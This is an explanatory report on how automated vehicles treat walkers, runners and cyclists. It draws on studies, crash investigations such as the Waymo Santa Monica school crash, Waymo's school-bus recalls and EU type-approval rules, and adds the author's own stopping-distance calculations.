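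*Has Waymo Caused a Fatal Crash*, an analysis of the federal file by the law firm Reyes Law, counts 1,434 separate crashes between June 2025 and July 2026, of which 1,200 involved Waymo. One of them was fatal. The companies write the crash descriptions themselves and may correct them later, and the reports are not findings of fault. Calculating a crash rate requires the number of miles driven, and comparing it with human driving requires a comparable count for human drivers.

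### Fixes

Uber stopped testing on public roads immediately after the Tempe crash and resumed nine months later with different software. The new version kept an object's tracking history when its label changed, and allowed for pedestrians crossing mid-block. Uber removed the one-second pause and let the car brake hard even when braking could only soften an impact. It also raised the limit on how fast braking could build up from 5 to 20 m/s³, which cut the time to reach full braking from 1.4 to 0.35 seconds. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on as a backup. Each car again carried two people, and a camera alerted supervisors when the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds.

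Uber then simulated the Tempe crash with the new software, which classified Herzberg as a pedestrian from 88 metres away and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact, early enough to prevent the crash. Uber ran this test itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied, so it shows that they had fixed the known faults but gives little evidence about unknown ones.

Cruise issued a safety recall, but its robotaxi business eventually closed. Koopman proposed keeping a car still until a person has checked the scene. This proposal applies to any operator, though the Scottsdale case shows that someone must make that check within seconds.

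Uber also reduced its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph, which can help even when engineers have not foreseen an error. A car at 25 mph needs 14.5 metres to stop, and the test car was still about 22 metres from Herzberg when its software first recognised the emergency.

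## How do walkers, runners and cyclists behave around automated vehicles?

Uber's software in Tempe did not account for people crossing a road away from a crosswalk. Developers can make a similar mistake by assuming that people in plain view of the car will look at it, understand what it is about to do and wait if it is not going to stop. Morris, Craig and colleagues (2024), in *Assessment of Pedestrian Safety and Driver Behavior Near an Automated Vehicle*, interviewed representatives of three shuttle companies. One representative said the technology assumes that pedestrians and drivers will obey the law.

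Walkers, runners and cyclists differ in how often they fail to look or wait, which affects how much an ADS can rely on them.

### Runners in front of a virtual car

Nearly all experiments on pedestrians and AVs have used people who were walking or standing still. *Running into Traffic* (Al-Taie, Goodge and colleagues, 2026) was the first to test runners. Its 24 participants wore a headset that overlaid a virtual street on a real, traffic-free outdoor space, so they could physically run towards a life-size virtual car. They had 30 metres to reach their usual pace before a two-lane side road without traffic lights. The car, a small Citroën with nobody in it, came from their left at 48 km/h (30 mph) in the far lane and reached the crossing at about the same time as they did. It either stopped at the give-way line or kept its speed and turned onto the main road.

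Each participant did 12 trials, six walking and six running. Each set of six included a yielding car and a non-yielding car under each of three display conditions. In one condition, a ring of lights around the car pulsed green if the car was going to yield and flashed red if it was not. In another, a band of cyan lights on the front bumper swept inwards for yielding and outwards for not yielding. In the third, the car had no display. The experimenter showed participants photographs of the displays beforehand.

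The table gives average speeds and ratings, and the number of collisions. Ratings run from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Measure | Walking | Running | Red/green ring | Cyan band | No display |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing speed (m/s) | 1.75 | 2.62 | 2.64 | 1.95 | 1.98 |
| Relied on the display more than on the car's driving | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.1 | – |
| Crossing decision was risky | 2.2 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
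| Felt safe crossing | 3.9 | 3.3 | 4.3 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Collisions | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

Participants stopped 163 times in 144 walking trials and 63 times in 144 running trials. Walkers used these stops to compare the lights with the car's movement. Runners mostly kept going and turned their heads further to check the car. Several said that slowing down and speeding up again takes effort, and one said it was important to "keep running and don't stop". People stopped more often for a car that did not yield (130 times against 96), but their average speed was nearly the same whether it yielded or not.

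The cyan band suited runners badly, and 46% of participants ranked it worst for running. Each display began to signal when the car was 15 metres away, and a car travelling at 48 km/h covers that distance in 1.1 seconds. One sweep of the cyan band takes a second, so a runner saw about one sweep if the car kept its speed. The red and green ring used colour, which people can take in at a glance, and participants crossed about a third faster with it than in the other two conditions.

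Al-Taie and colleagues found that people relied on the display most when they were running and the car had the ring. Across both displays, however, reliance did not differ significantly between running and walking, so the statistics support a narrower claim than the one the researchers stress, that runners relied heavily on the display.

All three collisions happened when a runner met a car that did not yield. One runner, facing a car without a display, misread what it would do. The other two had seen a red light, according to the University of Glasgow's *Self-driving cars may need to adapt to share roads safely with runners* (2026), a public summary of the experiment. One of them told the researchers that the light had let them know earlier than usual that the car would not stop, so they sped up to get across first.

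All three collisions involved runners, but three are too few to show that runners are more likely than walkers to be hit. If the two groups had been equally at risk, all three would have involved runners by chance about one time in eight. The evidence for a difference in stopping is much more convincing because it comes from many more events.

The sample was also small and young. Al-Taie and colleagues report an average age of 25, a standard deviation of 5.6 and a range of 18 to 61. These figures cannot all be right, because a single 61-year-old among 24 people would push the standard deviation above 7. All participants had some experience of running, and most ran several times a week. Most importantly, they knew the car could not hurt them. Some runners who raced to cross before the virtual car would presumably stop for a real one, so the experiment is better evidence of how runners use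 their time and attention than of how often they would run out in front of traffic.

### People near real vehicles

Hulse (2023), in *Pedestrians’ perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions*, observed the public around real AVs. In 2018, four pods marked "driverless" on their sides ran at 9 mph (4.2 m/s) through a space in Greenwich, London, shared with people on foot and cyclists. Each carried a steward who could take over. Over five weeks, researchers recorded 66 people who reached an unmarked crossing point as a pod approached and 264 who met one along the path.

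At the crossing point, 89% did not wait; 48% crossed in front of the pod and 41% walked round behind it. Of those who crossed in front, about half stepped out when the pod was 10 metres away or less, and 22% were inattentive, for instance using a phone. This was less dangerous than it sounds because a pod at 9 mph takes 2.4 seconds to cover 10 metres and could stop in a little over 3 metres if it braked hard after a half-second delay. A car at 30 mph covers 10 metres in three-quarters of a second and needs 20 metres to stop. The same behaviour would often be fatal in front of a real car moving like the virtual one in the runner experiment.

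The only two joggers who came to the crossing point both stopped running before they reached it and started again on the far side. Two people are too few to show how common this is, but some runners do stop running when the vehicle is real, even if it is slow.

Along the path, 95% of people moved aside for a pod coming towards them and 73% for one coming from behind. Hulse suspects that many of those who did not move aside had not noticed the quiet electric vehicle behind them. Joggers and cyclists, about two dozen of each, gave way about as often as walkers but rarely changed speed. Only 6% of joggers and 7% of cyclists slowed down, compared with 33% of walkers. Runners in both studies tended to keep their pace, so an ADS can seldom rely on a drop in speed to tell that a runner has noticed the car.

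Al-Taie and colleagues report that in their earlier experiment, cyclists wearing eye-tracking glasses in ordinary traffic consistently looked at the bodies of vehicles and at their windscreens, where they would expect to see a driver. Some people keep this habit when the driver's seat is empty. For *It's just another car driving*, Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues (2025) interviewed 52 residents of US cities where driverless cars operate, and nine described making eye contact with the car itself. Twenty were unsure whether such a car had detected them. One, who seems to have been cycling, said they could have shouted or rung a bell at a human driver, but the car never stopped and they felt powerless.

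In these interviews, caution was the most common response. Nineteen people said they were more careful around AVs than around other cars, and 17 waited for them to pass. One recalled standing at the roadside at night until an empty car had gone by.

### Will people step out more once they trust the cars?

Such caution may wear off. Adam Millard-Ball, who studies urban planning, argued in 2018 that people will step out more freely once they know that AVs will yield. He treated crossing the road as a game of chicken, in which the pedestrian and the driver each want the other to give way, but a collision is far worse for the pedestrian. Pedestrians often wait because they cannot tell which drivers are drunk, distracted or unwilling to stop. An AV that always stops removes that doubt, so pedestrians can walk out in front of it and make it wait. Millard-Ball expected this to favour pedestrians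 in city neighbourhoods and to slow AVs down, which might put people off using them.

A simplified version of the argument fits in one inequality. A person steps out if

p × C < W

where *p* is the chance, as she sees it, that the car will not stop, *C* is the cost of being hit and *W* is the cost of waiting. If she considers being hit a million times worse than a short wait, she steps out only when she puts *p* below one in a million. Waiting costs a runner more because it breaks her stride, so she should accept a higher *p* than a walker does. The inequality also shows why the simulated collisions need care, since *C* was close to zero for people who knew the car was virtual.

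The argument holds only if people believe that AVs are safer to step in front of. Before the pods arrived, Hulse tested this with a survey of 267 people who lived or worked in Greenwich. They rated the risk to pedestrians as about the same around AVs and human-driven vehicles. Hulse concluded from the survey and the observations that, contrary to the prediction, people did not take more risks around AVs.

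The crossing figures are less clear. In Greenwich, 89% of pedestrians did not wait, compared with 60% to 65% at unmarked crossing points in earlier studies of ordinary traffic that Hulse cites. But those studies took place elsewhere and among other vehicles, and Hulse had no human-driven cars at the same spot for comparison. The pods were also new, so nobody had had time to learn how they behaved. The study therefore leaves Millard-Ball's prediction about experienced pedestrians largely untested.

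Nordhoff and colleagues' 52 interviewees did have experience with AVs, and ten of them described people taking advantage of the vehicles. One waited until the last second to step off the kerb and make the car stop. Another rode a bicycle more and more slowly in front of a Cruise car until it stopped. A third, who had often ridden in AVs, was certain that they would stop for someone crossing. This behaviour is much as Millard-Ball described in his game. The interviews cannot show how common it is among the public, because nine of the interviewees came from a Reddit forum on self-driving cars or through its members, and the counts include only what people chose to talk about.

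Seeing AVs stop many times can make people overconfident, because the cars usually had room to stop. A car travelling at 25 mph cannot stop for a person who steps out 8 metres ahead. One interviewee no longer worried about crossing in front of AVs because they had repeatedly stopped. The same person had recently been jogging across a side street when a car turned into it without slowing down.

### The driver behind the shuttle

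A pedestrian who correctly trusts an AV to stop may still be in danger from the driver behind it. Morris and colleagues studied a slow automated shuttle in Rochester, Minnesota, on 27 days. At crossings without traffic lights, a researcher put one foot into the road and looked at the oncoming traffic while a colleague recorded what the drivers did. The shuttle yielded more reliably than human drivers. An average of 0.16 vehicles failed to yield in crossings that involved the shuttle, compared with 0.74 in crossings that involved only ordinary vehicles.

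The danger came from what road-safety researchers call a multiple-threat pass, in which one vehicle stops for a pedestrian and another overtakes it at the crossing. The stopped vehicle hides the pedestrian and the overtaking driver from each other. Morris and colleagues recorded ten such passes in 55 crossings with the shuttle and five in 924 without it, so the rate was more than 30 times as high with the shuttle. Ten events give only a rough estimate of the size of the effect, but a difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

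Morris and colleagues attribute the passes to the shuttle's very low speed, the queues that built up behind it and its poor communication with other road users. They recommend speeds closer to those of the surrounding traffic. Such passes limit the benefit of making an AV extremely cautious on a road with more than one lane in each direction. They also mean that a signal such as "I am stopping for you" can mislead, because it does not show whether vehicles in the next lane will stop.

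### Can external displays replace the driver's signals?

Designers have proposed external displays to make up for the missing driver, and many people who live among AVs like the idea. In interviews by Nordhoff and colleagues, 37 people supported screens with symbols or text, 18 supported lights, and 16 thought explicit signals unnecessary.

*eHMI for All* (Colley, Kopp and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one display can serve different road users. Forty people aged 21 to 30 took the roles of pedestrian, cyclist and driver in virtual reality. The cyclists rode a stationary bicycle with a wind machine and went straight on at a junction where AVs were turning right across their path. In half of the trials the AV had a band of cyan lights on all four sides, which blinked slowly when the AV yielded. Nobody told the participants what the lights meant.

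People in all three roles felt safer with the display, rating their safety at 1.6 on a scale from −3 to +3, compared with 0.6 without it. They also reported more trust and less mental effort. Their behaviour changed much less. Drivers entered the junction 1.3 seconds sooner with the display, cyclists took 1.4 seconds longer, and pedestrians showed no significant difference. Cyclists first looked at the AV about 3.4 seconds sooner with the display when other people were crossing ahead of them, but the display made almost no difference in the simpler scenes.

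The AV yielded in every trial, so trusting it was always the right decision. People in all three roles found the same display helpful when the car was stopping for them, but the experiment cannot show what they would do if the lights were wrong or if they thought a signal meant for someone else was for them. The experiment again included no runners.

Feeling safer is a doubtful goal if it makes people less careful. In the runner experiment, participants felt safest with the red and green ring, and two of the three collisions involved it. Nordhoff and colleagues cite two studies in which pedestrians trusted a vehicle more when it had a display and so crossed earlier, but also several in which a display made no difference to crossing decisions.

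Al-Taie and colleagues intended the green light to mean that the car would yield, but they warn that people may read red and green as instructions, as they do at traffic lights. The University of Glasgow's own summary describes green as showing that it was safe to continue, yet an AV's light signals only that vehicle's intention, and a van in the next lane may not yield. Al-Taie and colleagues propose a replacement called DualBeam, which they have not yet tested. It shows amber lights in an upper row when the car will not yield and purple lights in a lower row when it will.

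*Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) reviews 620 publications from 2014 to 2025 to see whether research on external displays is converging. Researchers broadly agree that displays should use simple visual signals that make the vehicle's intention clear. They still disagree about whether AVs need displays, and about details such as colour. In practice, Waymo uses a roof-mounted sign, Mercedes-Benz has approval for turquoise lights that show when its system is driving, and most AVs in China appear to have no dedicated display.

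The review also shows that the evidence is narrow. Of its publications, 424 cover pedestrians and 51 cover cyclists. Only ten studies looked at places where AVs already operate, and only four looked at distracted people. Tran and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that virtual reality studies tended to clearly favour displays, while tests with physical prototypes gave mixed results. Most of the support for displays therefore comes from attentive volunteers in virtual reality.

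A vehicle's movement can also be a signal. One shuttle company told Morris and colleagues that pedestrians disliked the vehicle stopping exactly at the white line, so the company moved the stopping point back 4 feet (1.2 metres). Slowing early and stopping well short shows people what the vehicle is doing and gives it more room if someone does something unexpected.

### Someone who is not looking

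Unlike braking, a display can prevent a collision only if the person responds to it. The ADS must detect the person and show the correct signal, and the person must then see it, understand it, believe it and act on it in time. If each of these six steps succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, all six would succeed only 74% of the time.

Many people will not see the signal. In Greenwich, 17% of those at the crossing point were inattentive, and Hulse cites a small German study that recorded three inattentive pedestrians crossing less than 10 metres in front of an AV. Blind pedestrians cannot use lights, and a cyclist riding ahead of the car has their back to it. A parked van can hide the display from a runner behind it and hide her from the car's sensors. When she comes out at an easy pace, she may reach the car's path in just over half a second.

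The display also depends on the same perception system as the brakes. If the ADS has not detected someone, the car does not brake for them and the display does not warn them. In the ring design that Al-Taie and colleagues tested, a steady cyan light means the car is driving itself and its sensors are working. Someone the sensors have missed could find that light reassuring.

Sound can reach people who are looking the other way. In Nordhoff and colleagues' interviews, 27 people wanted to hear AVs coming, though 11 objected to the noise or distraction. Al-Taie and colleagues left sound out of their displays because street noise can drown it out and people find it hard to tell which vehicle it comes from. Some runners in their study suggested alerts through earphones or a smartwatch, but like beacons for cyclists, these would protect only the people who carry them.

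## What speed should an automated vehicle choose where someone may step out?

An automated vehicle can't brake for a child or signal to her with a display until its sensors detect her, so her safety depends largely on the speed the ADS has already chosen. A crash outside a school in Santa Monica, California, has put the choice of speed before two federal agencies.

### Outside a school in Santa Monica

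At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who was crossing 24th Street. The fullest independent account is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which draws on video from the car and a school surveillance camera. The Waymo had just dropped off a passenger at the stop sign in front of the elementary school and turned left into 24th Street. In the opposite lane, five vehicles were queueing for the same junction. The girl got out of the kerb side of the last vehicle, went round its front and crossed quickly behind the next one, a Chevrolet Suburban, which is a large SUV. The Waymo, travelling at 17 mph, braked and hit her near its front right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

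The speed limit at that spot was 25 mph. A 15 mph school zone ended about 40 feet (12 metres) before it, a distance a car at 17 mph covers in 1.6 seconds.

The car stopped almost at once and did not move again until a remote worker in Michigan, who had called 911, directed it to the kerb. Koopman had urged this kind of human help after the Cruise crash.

The NTSB gives no impact speed. Waymo writes in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit her. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. In Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, called on Waymo to release its video because it would also show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

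The NTSB's preliminary account, dated 3 March 2026, names no probable cause, and no final report appears to have followed by early December. NHTSA opened its own defect investigation on 28 January. A Reuters story of 9 November, published in Claims Journal as *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), mentions that investigation but does not report that it has closed.

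### What two miles per hour would have changed

The following calculation is the author's own, not Waymo's or the investigators'. Suppose a slower car had been in the same place when the girl appeared, with the same delay and the same constant braking. If the Waymo slowed from 17 to 6 mph, braking reduced the square of its speed by 17² − 6² = 253. The same braking distance would therefore be enough to stop a car that started at √253 mph, or about 16 mph. The slower car would also travel less far during the delay, leaving it more distance for braking, so it would stop before reaching her whatever the delay and braking rate were.

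Assuming the half-second delay and 7 m/s² braking of the earlier examples, she would have come into view 7.4 metres ahead of the car. At 15 mph, the car would have stopped about 85 centimetres short of her.

On the same assumptions, the car was only about 5 metres past the end of the 15 mph zone when she appeared. If it kept to that limit inside the zone, it must have sped up by 2 mph within those 5 metres, which takes only ordinary acceleration. The NTSB has not published the car's speed inside the zone.

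The calculation depends on Waymo's figure for the impact speed. If the car actually hit her at 10 mph, the threshold falls from 16 mph to just under 14. The calculation also leaves out the girl's timing. She was crossing from the car's left, and the car hit her near its right headlight, so she had almost cleared its path. If it had driven more slowly along the whole block, she would probably have crossed before it reached her. On another morning, a slower car might arrive just as a child runs out, when a faster one would already have passed. Driving slowly does not prevent bad timing, but it makes a stop more likely and a collision less severe.

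### "Appropriate caution"

The Waymo was travelling 8 mph below the speed limit, but it may still have been going too fast. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA sets out to investigate whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" close to a school at drop-off time, with young pedestrians about. NHTSA notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. It plans to examine how Waymo intends its cars to behave in and around school zones, including whether they keep to posted limits, and what the car did after the impact.

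A child is more likely to run into the road at 8:30 on a school morning than at 3:00 at night, but the posted limit is the same unless a sign sets special hours. The limit is therefore a maximum, and "appropriate caution" concerns the choice of speed below it.

NHTSA's interest in intended behaviour matters because the car may have been travelling at 17 mph for either of two reasons. It had just turned a corner and may simply have been accelerating. If so, at an ordinary rate it would have reached 25 mph about three seconds later, while passing the same queue of cars. Or the software may have limited its speed because of the queue, the children or the time of day, in which case the dispute is about whether it slowed enough. The car's logs should show which explanation is right, but Waymo's public account does not.

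### An attentive human in the same emergency

Waymo's figure of 14 mph comes from its NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict") model, which represents a sober driver who is looking at the hazard when it arises. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) explains how the company uses the model.

The model's response time comes from data on human drivers who had their eyes on the road when a conflict began. It responds faster when a situation turns dangerous more abruptly. The simulation then tries braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps whichever gives the best outcome, which no real driver can do. Before a new driverless service begins, Waymo requires its software to have no more collisions and no more serious injuries than the model in each group of scenarios. In some scenarios, which resemble Santa Monica,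 pedestrians come out from behind double-parked vehicles. Waymo assumes a quicker human driver in tests with pedestrians and cyclists than in tests with vehicles, which makes the pedestrian and cyclist tests harder for its software to pass.

Comparing an automated vehicle with a model of an always-attentive human driver is a demanding test of its reactions, because no real driver is always attentive. Waymo's software passes this test in the company's own published simulations. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, reconstructed 16 conflicts from fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software prevented 12 of the crashes and reduced serious-injury risk by 93%, while the model prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84%.

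But the model takes the car's approach speed as given. Scanlon and colleagues write that it "inherits the pre-conflict behaviors" of the system under test, so the modelled human in Santa Monica also drove past the queue at 17 mph.

The table, also the author's own arithmetic, keeps the girl 7.4 metres ahead and assumes that the modelled human and the car both brake at 7 m/s² without swerving. The human would hit her at 14 mph only if they started braking about 0.3 seconds later than the car.

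| Approach speed | Impact speed, car (0.5 s delay) | Impact speed, modelled human (0.8 s delay) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | stops | stops |
| 15 mph | stops | 9 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 20 mph | 14 mph | just under 20 mph |
| 25 mph | 22 mph | 25 mph |

The car does at least as well as the NIEON model of a human driver in every row. At 25 mph, it would have hit the girl at 22 mph and still done better than the model. Comparing a car with NIEON can therefore show that it reacts well, but not that it was driving at a sensible speed.

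### A careful human before the emergency

Koopman argues in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that an automated vehicle should be compared with a careful and competent driver, who adjusts to visible risks before any child appears. He writes that a young child emerging between stopped cars is an ordinary event at drop-off. He considers models like NIEON useful but says they do not cover a failure to react to a risky setting. He told Axios that a careful and competent driver would have slowed down in the drop-off traffic or taken another route, and that older drivers have much better safety records than young ones despite slower reflexes.

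The arithmetic supports his main point. In the example, a human who approached at 13 mph would have stopped before reaching the girl, even with the slower 0.8-second response. Driving 4 mph slower would have helped her more than reacting 0.3 seconds faster.

Speed also determines how long a person is visible before the car arrives. Without braking, a car covers 7.4 metres in 0.7 seconds at 25 mph and in 1.7 seconds at 10 mph. In *OnCue*'s simulations, a simple planner hit the pedestrian in all 16 tests with half a second of visibility, but in at most 20% of tests with 1.5 seconds or more.

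Koopman contrasts the careful driver with a robot that drives obliviously at the posted limit. That part of his criticism fits this crash less well, because the NTSB later reported that the Waymo was travelling well below the limit. He also acknowledges that outsiders do not know whether the car adapted its behaviour.

A larger difficulty is that "careful and competent" is easy to apply with hindsight. If the girl had waited ten seconds, few people would have called 17 mph careless. Neither Koopman nor NHTSA says what speed a careful driver would have chosen. Typical drivers are not a good guide either. Billy Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymos keep to the speed limit in school zones while many humans do not, and that the collision would have been much worse at a higher speed.

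Investigators could make the standard testable by measuring how fast human drivers pass the same queue at the same hour on ordinary school days, then comparing the Waymo with, for instance, the slowest quarter of them rather than the average. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, point out that simulated tests of automated driving concentrate on avoiding collisions. They propose a framework that would also score careful driving, both in single scenarios and across a vehicle's overall behaviour.

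### Stopping for children nobody can see

With a fixed rule, the ADS may not need to estimate the risk. On a two-lane road without a median, every US state requires traffic in both directions to stop for a school bus that has stopped to load or unload. Drivers must stop whether or not they can see a child, so the ADS only has to recognise the bus and its signals, then stop and wait.

Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to stay stopped for school buses. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a case in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. The car approached from a side street and stopped, then drove round the front of the bus. It passed the bus's crossing arm close to the students who were getting off, then passed the stop arm on the other side.

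Waymo explained the fault when it recalled the software of 3,067 cars that December. According to its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that were stopping or had stopped for buses set off too early. Waymo had designed the software not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses. After an update released in August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, it sometimes calculated that the waiting car was in the bus's way and prioritized clearing the way over staying stopped.

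Waymo reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions. It also said the sensors that detect people were fully working when its cars drove past the school buses. That is not very reassuring, because the law requires drivers to stop where a bus can hide a child from any sensor.

Waymo finished installing new software on 17 November 2025, but on 12 January 2026 another of its cars passed a school bus in Austin, Texas, this time because a remote worker made a mistake. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop, and it sent the worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

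Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that by late January the Austin school district had counted 23 cases of driverless cars illegally passing stopped school buses, and Atlanta's had counted nine. Austin officials described one car that drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road, according to Government Technology. Human drivers break the same law an estimated 42 million times a year in the United States. Waymo says its cars do better around school buses than human drivers, while Koopman says they may do ten times worse. Neither claim comes with a published count of the stopped buses the cars encountered.

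On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars to check whether a recall had fixed the defect. The agency says that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the new software, and it will look for their causes. Opening the query does not mean NHTSA has found that the fix failed. Because the period after the fix is longer than the period before it, most incidents could fall after the fix even if their rate had dropped. Still, the repeated violations are evidence against Riggs's expectation that a fleet that learns from its mistakes should not repeat them. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). NHTSA's and Waymo's statements can both be true if most of the later incidents happened between November and March.

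### What operators, schools and researchers propose

Operators have published little about how their software picks a speed where people may be hidden, and more about which roads they use. When Waymo began driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, it kept to roads with limits of 30 mph or less, according to Kusano and colleagues, while its suburban service near Phoenix used roads with limits of up to 45 mph. Uber capped its test cars at 25 mph after the Tempe crash. In Waymo's *Advancing Vision Zero* (2025), the company's director of safety research says its published studies, including one on speed, help guide its approach. That statement does not include the speed at which a Waymo will pass a line of parked cars.

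The training program in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* shows what a published rule could look like. The simulated car slows gently, at 2 m/s², to 4 m/s (9 mph) by the time its front bumper reaches the vehicle blocking its view, and holds that speed past the blocked area. If someone comes out, the car brakes to a stop, waits until they are 1.5 metres beyond the middle of its path, then waits another half-second before speeding up. The car also slows down in matching scenes where nobody comes out. Under the assumptions used above, a car at 9 mph can stop in 3.1 metres, well short of the 7.4 metres in the Santa Monica example.

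School districts in Austin and Atlanta have asked for more than lower speeds, requesting that Waymo not offer rides during pickup and drop-off hours. After the Santa Monica crash, critics including labour leaders called for a suspension, according to Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Says Autonomous System Reduced Impact Speed in Santa Monica Crash*.

Keeping the cars away at those hours would prevent their errors near schools. But the passenger whom the Waymo dropped off that morning might otherwise have come in a car with a human driver, which would have passed the same children. A narrower restriction would let the cars run but have them avoid the block outside the school and drop passengers a street or two away, so passengers would have a short walk. Koopman similarly suggests taking another route.

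### What driving slowly costs

A car that drives 200 metres past a school at 15 mph instead of 25 loses 12 seconds. Following the 9 mph rule along a kilometre of parked cars would add about 2 minutes and 40 seconds. Few passengers would mind the shorter delay, but many passengers and the drivers behind them would mind the longer one if it happened on every trip.

Slow or hesitant cars can also cause crashes. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) warns that a car that brakes harder or earlier than surrounding drivers expect may be hit from behind. *Part II* (2026) tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation. The system overreacted in 81% of cases where another vehicle cut in front of it. In 71% of the crosswalk cases, it waited several seconds after a pedestrian or cyclist had finished crossing.

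Waiting after a person has crossed does not help that person, and it encourages drivers behind to overtake, as they did with the shuttle in Rochester. But slowing gently before a blocked view makes a later emergency stop less likely.

In Waymo's collision tests, Kusano and colleagues do not estimate the risk that a hard stop causes another vehicle to crash into the car, because they would have to predict how other drivers behave. The tests therefore include neither the harm that hard braking may do to others nor the benefit of approaching slowly enough not to need it.

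Automated cars also cause trouble when they stop in the wrong place. During a power cut in December 2025, many Waymos blocked streets in San Francisco, and the company had to suspend its service. Operators have good reason to program their cars not to block traffic, but the school-bus recall shows the danger of letting that goal override a rule that protects children.

Slowing down makes the runner and the child safer, but it also delays passengers and following drivers and exposes them to some risk of a rear-end crash. In its tests, Waymo counts a crash between vehicles as a serious-injury event once the predicted risk of serious injury to someone involved reaches 5%. The threshold is 10% for an adult pedestrian or a cyclist and 1.5% for a child on foot. The child threshold is low because the injury estimates ignore a pedestrian's age. Kusano and colleagues do not explain why an adult on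 foot has a higher threshold than someone in a car. Choices like these determine whose injuries a developer notices, though the effect may be small because the software and the modelled human face the same thresholds.

Whether the 12-second delay is justified depends on how often someone runs out close in front of a car on that block. If a million cars passed the school at 15 mph instead of 25, their occupants would lose about 3,300 hours in total, counting one person per car. That would be hard to justify if a child ran out once in a million passes, but easy if it happened once in ten thousand. The higher rate is far more plausible at drop-off time than at midnight, so a slowdown limited to school hours gives more safety for each hour lost than one that applies all day. Operators are well placed to measure the actual rate because their cars also record the times a child runs out and is not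 hit.

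## What do laws and standards require for people outside the vehicle?

An operator can choose how fast its cars pass a school, up to the posted limit, unless a regulator sets further conditions. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it, a system called type approval. American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA investigates afterwards if it suspects a defect, as it did after the Santa Monica crash.

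### European Union: a walker at 5 km/h, a cyclist at 15

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the conditions for approving an automated driving system (ADS). It covers driverless vehicles that serve a set area or a fixed route, and cars that park themselves. At speeds up to 60 km/h (37 mph), the vehicle must avoid hitting anyone crossing in plain view, whether a pedestrian moving at up to 5 km/h or a cyclist moving at up to 15 km/h. If something hides the person, the vehicle does not have to avoid the collision, but it must reduce its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h (12 mph).

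The approval authority must carry out or witness track tests, including a pedestrian dummy crossing at 5 km/h, a cyclist dummy crossing at 15 km/h, and a right turn across a cyclist's path. The listed collision tests include no child dummy and no one stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. The authority may add such tests, and the regulation suggests the European consumer tests, which include a hidden child, as guidance.

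While the Commission was drafting the regulation, the European Transport Safety Council, the European Cyclists' Federation and the International Federation of Pedestrians objected to the speeds of 5 km/h for pedestrians and 15 km/h for cyclists. Their *Letter on Using Realistic Pedestrian and Cyclist Velocities* points out that these are commonly quoted averages, so roughly half of all people move faster. Dutch cyclists averaged 17.3 km/h in towns, and riders of ordinary electric bicycles averaged 20.1 km/h. Even a leisurely jogger can exceed 6.5 km/h. They asked the Commission to use the 95th percentile instead, with joggers and runners included. The Commission kept its figures, and the regulation's recitals give no reason for them.

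The letter slightly exaggerates in calling the faster half unprotected. For people moving faster than the two speeds, the ADS may switch from avoiding a collision to reducing its severity only if the manufacturer can show that this makes people safer. The ADS must also avoid "reasonably foreseeable collisions" in general. But nobody has to demonstrate on a track that the car stops for a runner.

At an easy 12.6 km/h, the runner is two and a half times as fast as the pedestrian dummy but slower than the cyclist dummy. A car that passes the cyclist test has therefore shown that it can brake in time for someone moving at her speed. The tests do not measure whether its software detects a running person as early as a cyclist and predicts her path correctly.

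### When the European rules count a person as visible

A separate clause covers road users who move into the car's lane, including pedestrians who may start to cross. The car must avoid them if they enter when the time to collision is longer than

v/(2a) + 0.25 seconds

where *v* is the closing speed and *a* is 6 m/s² for most vehicles. Multiplying by *v* gives the stopping-distance formula with a delay of a quarter of a second. At 50 km/h (31 mph) the threshold is 1.41 seconds, or just under 20 metres.

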